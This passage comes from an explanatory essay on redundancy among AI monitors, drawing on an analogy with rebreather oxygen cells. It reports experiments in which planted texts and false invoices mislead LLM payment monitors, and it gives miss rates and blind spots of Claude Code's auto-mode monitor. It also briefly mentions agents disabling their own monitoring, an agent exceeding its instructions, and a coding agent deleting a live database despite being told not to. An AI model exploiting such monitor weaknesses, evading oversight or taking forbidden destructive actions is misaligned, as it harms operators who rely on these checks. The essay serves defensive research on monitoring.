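Zanolini had also planted six texts, each aimed at two models, to try to produce this situation, but none did. An operator may therefore find it hard to predict which text will defeat a group of monitors. Zanolini reported the failed attempts as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

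Adding a fixed program as a thirteenth monitor repaired the weakness. The program compares the payment with the accounting record, and planted text does not affect it. When the text aimed at Gemma left only two readers of the invoice approving, the program approved too. The approvals then covered two records, so the payment went ahead. With the program included, a rule existed that could handle every attack on the lists. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The pre-registered plan included this 13-monitor group.

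The program's one approval was enough under the two-record rule, but it would not have corrected a majority vote, because the ten misled monitors would still have outnumbered the other three.

A false accounting record misleads both the program and a language model. If an attacker could falsify any one record and mislead every language model at the same time, a correct payment would get too few approvals. To withstand this, the operator would need three fixed programs, each checking a separate, independent record, so that two would still approve the payment.

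Zanolini concedes that language models would then be unnecessary for this task. They are useful when a program has no fields to compare, such as when a monitor has to read an email, assess a contract clause or check whether a software change meets its specification.

### Larger models

Zanolini also gave 340 of the pilot's cases to five larger models. These tests were not pre-registered, and they reused the texts aimed at the small models. Planted texts in the justification had very different effects:

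| Model | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |

Size does not explain the differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the four small models but did worse than three of them, and Gemma, the smallest, did best of the four. Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects on DeepSeek. In a smaller sample, the number of correct payments it blocked because of texts in the justification fell from 14 to 0 of 39. But the number of frauds it approved because of false notices that a supplier's account had changed rose from 4 to 15 of 15.

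Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons. Each was wrong exactly when its own record contained false payment details. Three monitors from different companies therefore gave no more protection than one when they read the same invoice. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the false invoice matches the fraudulent payment, so the model would approve it even after a careful comparison.

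Planted texts had no effect on Opus and Astra, so counting records did no better than an ordinary vote among their six monitors. Neither rule made an error on the test half of the attacks. Requiring every monitor to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because one false record was enough to stop a payment. With three DeepSeek monitors, even the best rule blocked 34.5%. Counting records is therefore most useful when planted texts mislead some monitors but not all.

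When the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. Combining different models should help with an error like this, since the others do not share it. But Opus was also the only model that reasoned at length about these cases, so the cause may be the long reasoning rather than the model itself.

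The suppliers and payments were fictional, and the task was well suited to counting records because three separate records contained the right answer. Many actions have only one source of evidence, or no answer everyone would agree on. As a next experiment, Zanolini suggests checking software changes against tests and a specification.

### Panels of AI judges

Research on AI judges has measured shared errors when no attacker is involved. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent judges. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people.

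The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. A calculation that assumed the judges' errors were independent, with an allowance for difficult items, predicted about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges would be expected to get only 0.02% wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The panel did better on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, but was still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

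More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments that had human verdicts. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

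When Jev was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if they erred independently. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. These percentages cover only each decision model's most confident errors, where a wrong answer may be especially plausible. On rating scales, all the judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings, so part of the overlap may come from people and models using the scales differently.

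Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using a decision model first and passing only its uncertain verdicts to a language model. This saved a lot of money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. But it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the language models mostly erred on the same cases as Jev.

Selecting monitors for low correlation may not help either. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that panels chosen this way did not beat the best single monitor.

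### Safety classifiers

Evidence on models that look for harmful content is less direct. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 such classifiers and finds that one kind of disguised request reduces their performance most, whether they check the request, the AI system's reasoning or its final answer. A shared weakness makes classifiers more likely to miss the same cases, but average scores don't measure how often this happens.

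*ShallowDefend* (2026) compares several safety judges case by case and finds a moderate positive correlation between their verdicts. This does not by itself show that their errors are correlated, because accurate judges also agree when they are right.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges often reach different verdicts on the same input and identify unsafe financial advice less reliably than violence. Disagreement reveals a possible error, but when all the judges miss the same problem, they agree, so comparing their verdicts does not reveal the miss.

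### What developers disclose

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one of Anthropic's production systems, which screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses two kinds of monitor. One is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the AI model's internal activity as the model generates text. The other is a separate language model that reads the conversation.

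The probe checks every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with the language model's to decide whether to block it. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues report that the two monitors seem to pick up complementary signals and that combining them can work better than either alone. This is encouraging evidence for diversity, since the monitors differ in method and input.

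The two stages work in sequence, so only exchanges that the probe flags reach the language model. Suppose the first stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second would miss 5% of all harmful exchanges. If their misses are independent, 5.95% get through. If the second stage would also miss everything the first one misses, 5% get through. Shared misses between the stages therefore do not make this system worse, but shared misses within the second stage limit what the combined score can add.

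Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only two weaknesses. The new classifier also used a larger model to check answers, which may explain some of the drop.

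Even so, the result suggests that separate inputs are useful when each one is sufficient on its own. Each of Zanolini's three records was enough to check a payment, so each monitor lost little by reading only one. In a conversation, however, a request or an answer may look harmless on its own even if the whole exchange is harmful.

OpenAI describes several layers of protection against cyberattacks. It trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs system-wide safety classifiers, and looks for misuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its protections again for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls Critical cyber capability. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability, and mentions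 limitations in monitoring.

Calculating how much protection layers provide together requires a record of which layers missed each harmful test case, not just a list of the layers. For three layers, eight totals would be enough, one for each combination of hits and misses. Outside researchers could then compare the number of joint misses with the number expected if the layers failed independently.

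*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls for measures of this kind because models from different companies may share training data and design choices. Zanolini knew of no earlier work that measured which sets of monitors fail together under attack, with false approvals and false blocks measured separately. All but one of the published designs Zanolini reviewed gave every monitor the same evidence. The exception was a system for checking payments.

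## Where the comparison between oxygen cells and AI monitors holds and where it fails

The rebreather analogy is weak evidence about AI monitors. It can suggest shared causes of failure to look for, because the same probability theory applies to both, but it cannot supply failure rates. How often two monitors fail together depends on how often a shared cause occurs and how many monitors it affects. We can't estimate how often a company receives a false invoice from how often condensation forms on oxygen cells. Even for hardware, published beta factors range from 1% to 40%, so a figure from one kind of equipment is a poor guess for another.

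### Shared causes on both sides

Ghanem's list of what AI systems can share resembles Jones's list for oxygen cells, although Ghanem's comes from research on software. It includes training data, a base model, a vendor, tools, instructions, a method of checking and a standard to check against.

The table pairs causes of joint failure in cells with their closest counterparts in monitors. "Measured" means an experiment varied the cause and counted joint failures, "plausible" means there is indirect evidence, and "untested" means the idea makes sense but there is no evidence from monitors.

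| Oxygen cells | AI monitors | Evidence for monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Same production batch | Same training data | Plausible: models share many errors, but no survey has isolated the cause |
| Same cell design | Same model architecture | Plausible: models with the same architecture err more alike, but they often share training too |
| Same calibration gas | Same test labels | Untested: answer keys contain mistakes, but their effect on monitors in use is unknown |
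| Moisture in the loop | Same input | Measured, for payment checks |
| Common electronics | Same software around the monitors | Plausible: one gap in the software can hide an action from every monitor |

The comparison between moisture on oxygen cells and input shared by AI monitors has the best support, from Zanolini's experiment with false records. Shared input is the more dangerous of the two because all the monitors read the same false invoice, while condensation may wet one cell and leave the next dry.

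Oxygen cells from the same batch can fail together, and so can AI monitors trained on the same data. A diver can reduce this risk by checking the date on a cell and buying the next one from a different batch, but the buyer of an AI monitor usually can't find out what its developer trained it on.

Test labels are comparable to calibration gas only if developers use them to train or adjust their monitors. A wrong label may then cause the same error in several monitors, just as the wrong gas shifts every cell's reading. If developers use the labels only for testing, a wrong one misleads the developers but doesn't change the monitors.

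Competing companies can also design similar monitors. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the monitors built into three coding agents. Those in Anthropic's Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code decide in two stages and read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. Both could therefore miss an error that only the results would reveal. The monitor in OpenAI's Codex reads shortened results and can look things up itself, so it may catch such an error.

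The last pair compares the parts around the cells with the parts around the monitors. Sieber and colleagues list the controller and the oxygen valve among a rebreather's critical, failure-prone parts, and all three cells depend on them. Monitors likewise depend on the software that decides which actions they see. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the user's project skip this monitor.

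*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that these unmonitored edits were an important reason for auto mode's misses. According to BestHub's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, and the summary's figures imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the monitor. Two more monitors behind the same filter would not have received those 51 either.

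### Questions without an agreed answer

The PO2 has one true value at any moment. If two cells differ, at least one is wrong, and a better instrument can show which. Pyle's team tested a new optical sensor over about 1,000 hours of diving and found many cases where the galvanic cells' readings differed from the sensor's. Pyle told DAN that the galvanic cells were wrong every time.

Some AI checks also have one right answer, such as whether an account number matches a supplier's record, but others require judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The monitor has to decide whether the request covers that. Two careful people might disagree about the answer, and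 a better instrument could not settle it.

Zanolini treats factual checks and judgement calls separately because they need different numbers of monitors. If up to f monitors may fail, a factual check needs at least 2f + 1 monitors, and a judgement call on which several systems must reach the same decision needs at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one failure therefore requires at least three monitors for a factual check and four for such a judgement call.

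The extra monitor is necessary because correct monitors may disagree on a judgement call. If two of three monitors can decide, one system might act on the verdicts of A and B and another on those of B and C. If B is faulty and gives them different verdicts, the systems may reach opposite decisions. If three of four monitors must agree, any two deciding groups share at least two monitors, at least one of which is correct. Zanolini tested only factual checks, so how monitors fail together on judgement calls remains unmeasured.

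An operator can turn some judgement calls into factual checks by writing down in advance what the agent may do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* uses 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of a project, each with a fixed set of permitted targets. It reports that monitors decide better when the permitted scope is explicit. A mistake in the written scope would still mislead every monitor that applies it.

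### Ageing cells and changing inputs

An oxygen cell uses up its lead and fails even if the diver does the same dive every week. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not wear out, so a monitor that handles a case correctly today should handle it equally well next year, but by then it may be receiving different cases.

In an extreme example from *GuardNet* (2026), a small detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples new to it, its F1 score was zero, which means it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to attacks published after the detector's release. The new examples may also differ in kind from those the detector was built to find, which could explain part of the failure.

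Changing inputs are more likely to make AI monitors fail together than wear is to make oxygen cells fail together. A diver can stagger wear by replacing the cells at different times, but a new type of fraud can reach every monitor on the same day. Using monitors released in different years might help, but only if their training makes them fail on different cases.

Gas does not react to being measured, but an AI agent can affect its monitors, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An outside attacker can also choose cases that particular monitors get wrong, as in Zanolini's tests.

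### Testing monitors with known cases

Testing a monitor on cases with known answers is the closest counterpart to flushing the loop with a known gas. Anthropic published such a test of auto mode with three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real ones in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
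|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false blocks but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It releases about 95% of the ordinary actions it reviews, but also about 11% of the real unauthorised ones. The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

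In the independent test, auto mode missed 81% of all unauthorised actions and 70% of those that reached the monitor. BestHub argues that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's 52 actions came from real use, while the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Each figure may be accurate for its own set of cases. The test's answer key may also contain errors, because another Claude model labelled which actions were unauthorised. People checked its labels, but an error it shared with the monitor could have hidden some failures.

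A separate experiment compared the monitor with people on the same dangerous commands. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 143 times, and the monitor blocked it 937 times. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, so the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

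| | Monitor blocked | Monitor approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the monitor both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if they had failed independently. The monitor missed 116 commands in total, so the overlap could have exceeded the expected number by at most about 16. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked and 5% of those it approved. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some cases are hard for everyone, even for components as different as a person and a language model. However, Anthropic does not give the number of different commands, and if there were only a few, one difficult command could account for much of the pattern.

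Known cases are more informative for a cell than for a monitor because a cell's response follows a simple curve. A cell that reads correctly at 0.84 and 1.6 bar will very probably read correctly at 1.2. A language model's verdicts do not follow such a curve. Ghanem cites work by Ullah and colleagues on GPT-4, now an old model. In about one case in six, trivial renaming in a program changed the model's verdict on whether the program was secure.

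Even oxygen cells have to be tested under the conditions in which they will be used. Undercurrent reports Sieber's complaint that divers calibrate them in cooler gas and at a lower PO2 than in use. A developer makes the same mistake by testing a monitor on crude attacks and then relying on it to catch subtle ones.

A monitor may also score well on a test because it has seen the test cases before. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen requests. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the requests from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public requests. The drop in accuracy varied greatly between models, and was only 6.5 percentage points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

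Part of Qwen3Guard's drop may have other causes. Young wrote many of the new requests to look like legitimate professional work, which makes them harder to classify. The new set also contained only 10 harmless requests, while more than a third of the public requests were harmless. A monitor that had seen neither set, caught half of the harmful requests and approved all the harmless ones would score about 70% on the public set and 53% on the new one. That difference of about 17 points is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop of 57 points.

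Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks to use in improving the monitor. Apollo then tested the improved monitor on attacks it had held back. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen, although attacks from another organisation might differ more from those.

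Repeated use can spoil a set of known cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how tuning an AI judge made it fit the tuning cases rather than human judgement in general. It recommends holding back a fixed set of cases and adding some whose listed answer no honest analysis could produce. An AI system that gives such an answer may have had access to the answer key, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate.

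*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that coincidence or a fault in the grading program can produce the same signal, and that a system that cheats only on some cases may avoid the planted ones. Ghanem adds that an attacker who learns the test cases can prepare for them. He recommends changing the cases regularly and repeating the measurement whenever a developer updates a model. The diluent used to check oxygen cells does not need to be kept secret, because a cell cannot learn to recognise it.

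### What to do when monitors disagree

A diver who distrusts the cells can switch to open circuit. Into the Planet mentions other options, including a diluent flush, for a diver who is at the back of a cave and not comfortable switching. An operator whose AI monitors disagree can hold the action, ask a person or stop the agent, and which of these is safe depends on the task.

When auto mode's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals, or the process ends if the agent is running without a person. These limits apply to repeated blocks by one monitor, but an operator could use the same steps for a split vote among several monitors.

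A person is a less dependable fallback than a separate gas supply. In Anthropic's experiment, letting either the tester or the monitor block a command would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers also became less attentive, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed constant. They were not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. In real use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command, which may mean they look more closely at larger, less frequent decisions.

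The voting rule should therefore keep requests to a person rare. Zanolini recommends asking a person only when an action fails the two-record rule. In one of Zanolini's illustrations, a fixed program approves a correct payment, while two language models each have an independent 30% chance of refusing it because their records look tampered with. The payment goes to a person 9% of the time under this rule, compared with 51% if every monitor had to approve.

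A person who reviews an action by reading only the record that misled the monitors may make the same mistake. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict, and that supervisors occasionally plant known faults to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

Holding an action for approval is not always safe. If an agent has noticed an intruder copying files, waiting gives the intruder more time. Ghanem suggests that a responsible person should decide beforehand which urgent actions an agent may take alone, and limit these to actions that are easy to undo. For an AI system, the ability to undo an action is often the closest equivalent to a diver's separate gas supply. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction not to change anything. The company recovered the data from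 a stored copy.

Another option is to try the action on a copy first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated environment and gives the monitor a short report of what changed. In one example, the user asked the agent to run a tool that installs a program. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it, but the tool also replaced the program's source code with a comment. The monitor saw this in the report and blocked the command. The agent then copied the files itself without damaging the source. In another example, the report showed a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes because the command also deleted three tables.

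The report raised the cost of approval only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task, and running an allowed command in the isolated environment added about half a second. In both examples, a monitor succeeded with evidence that was not in the text of the command. The examples do not establish how often the method works. It suits only actions that a copy of the system can reproduce, which excludes a real payment or an e-mail to a customer.
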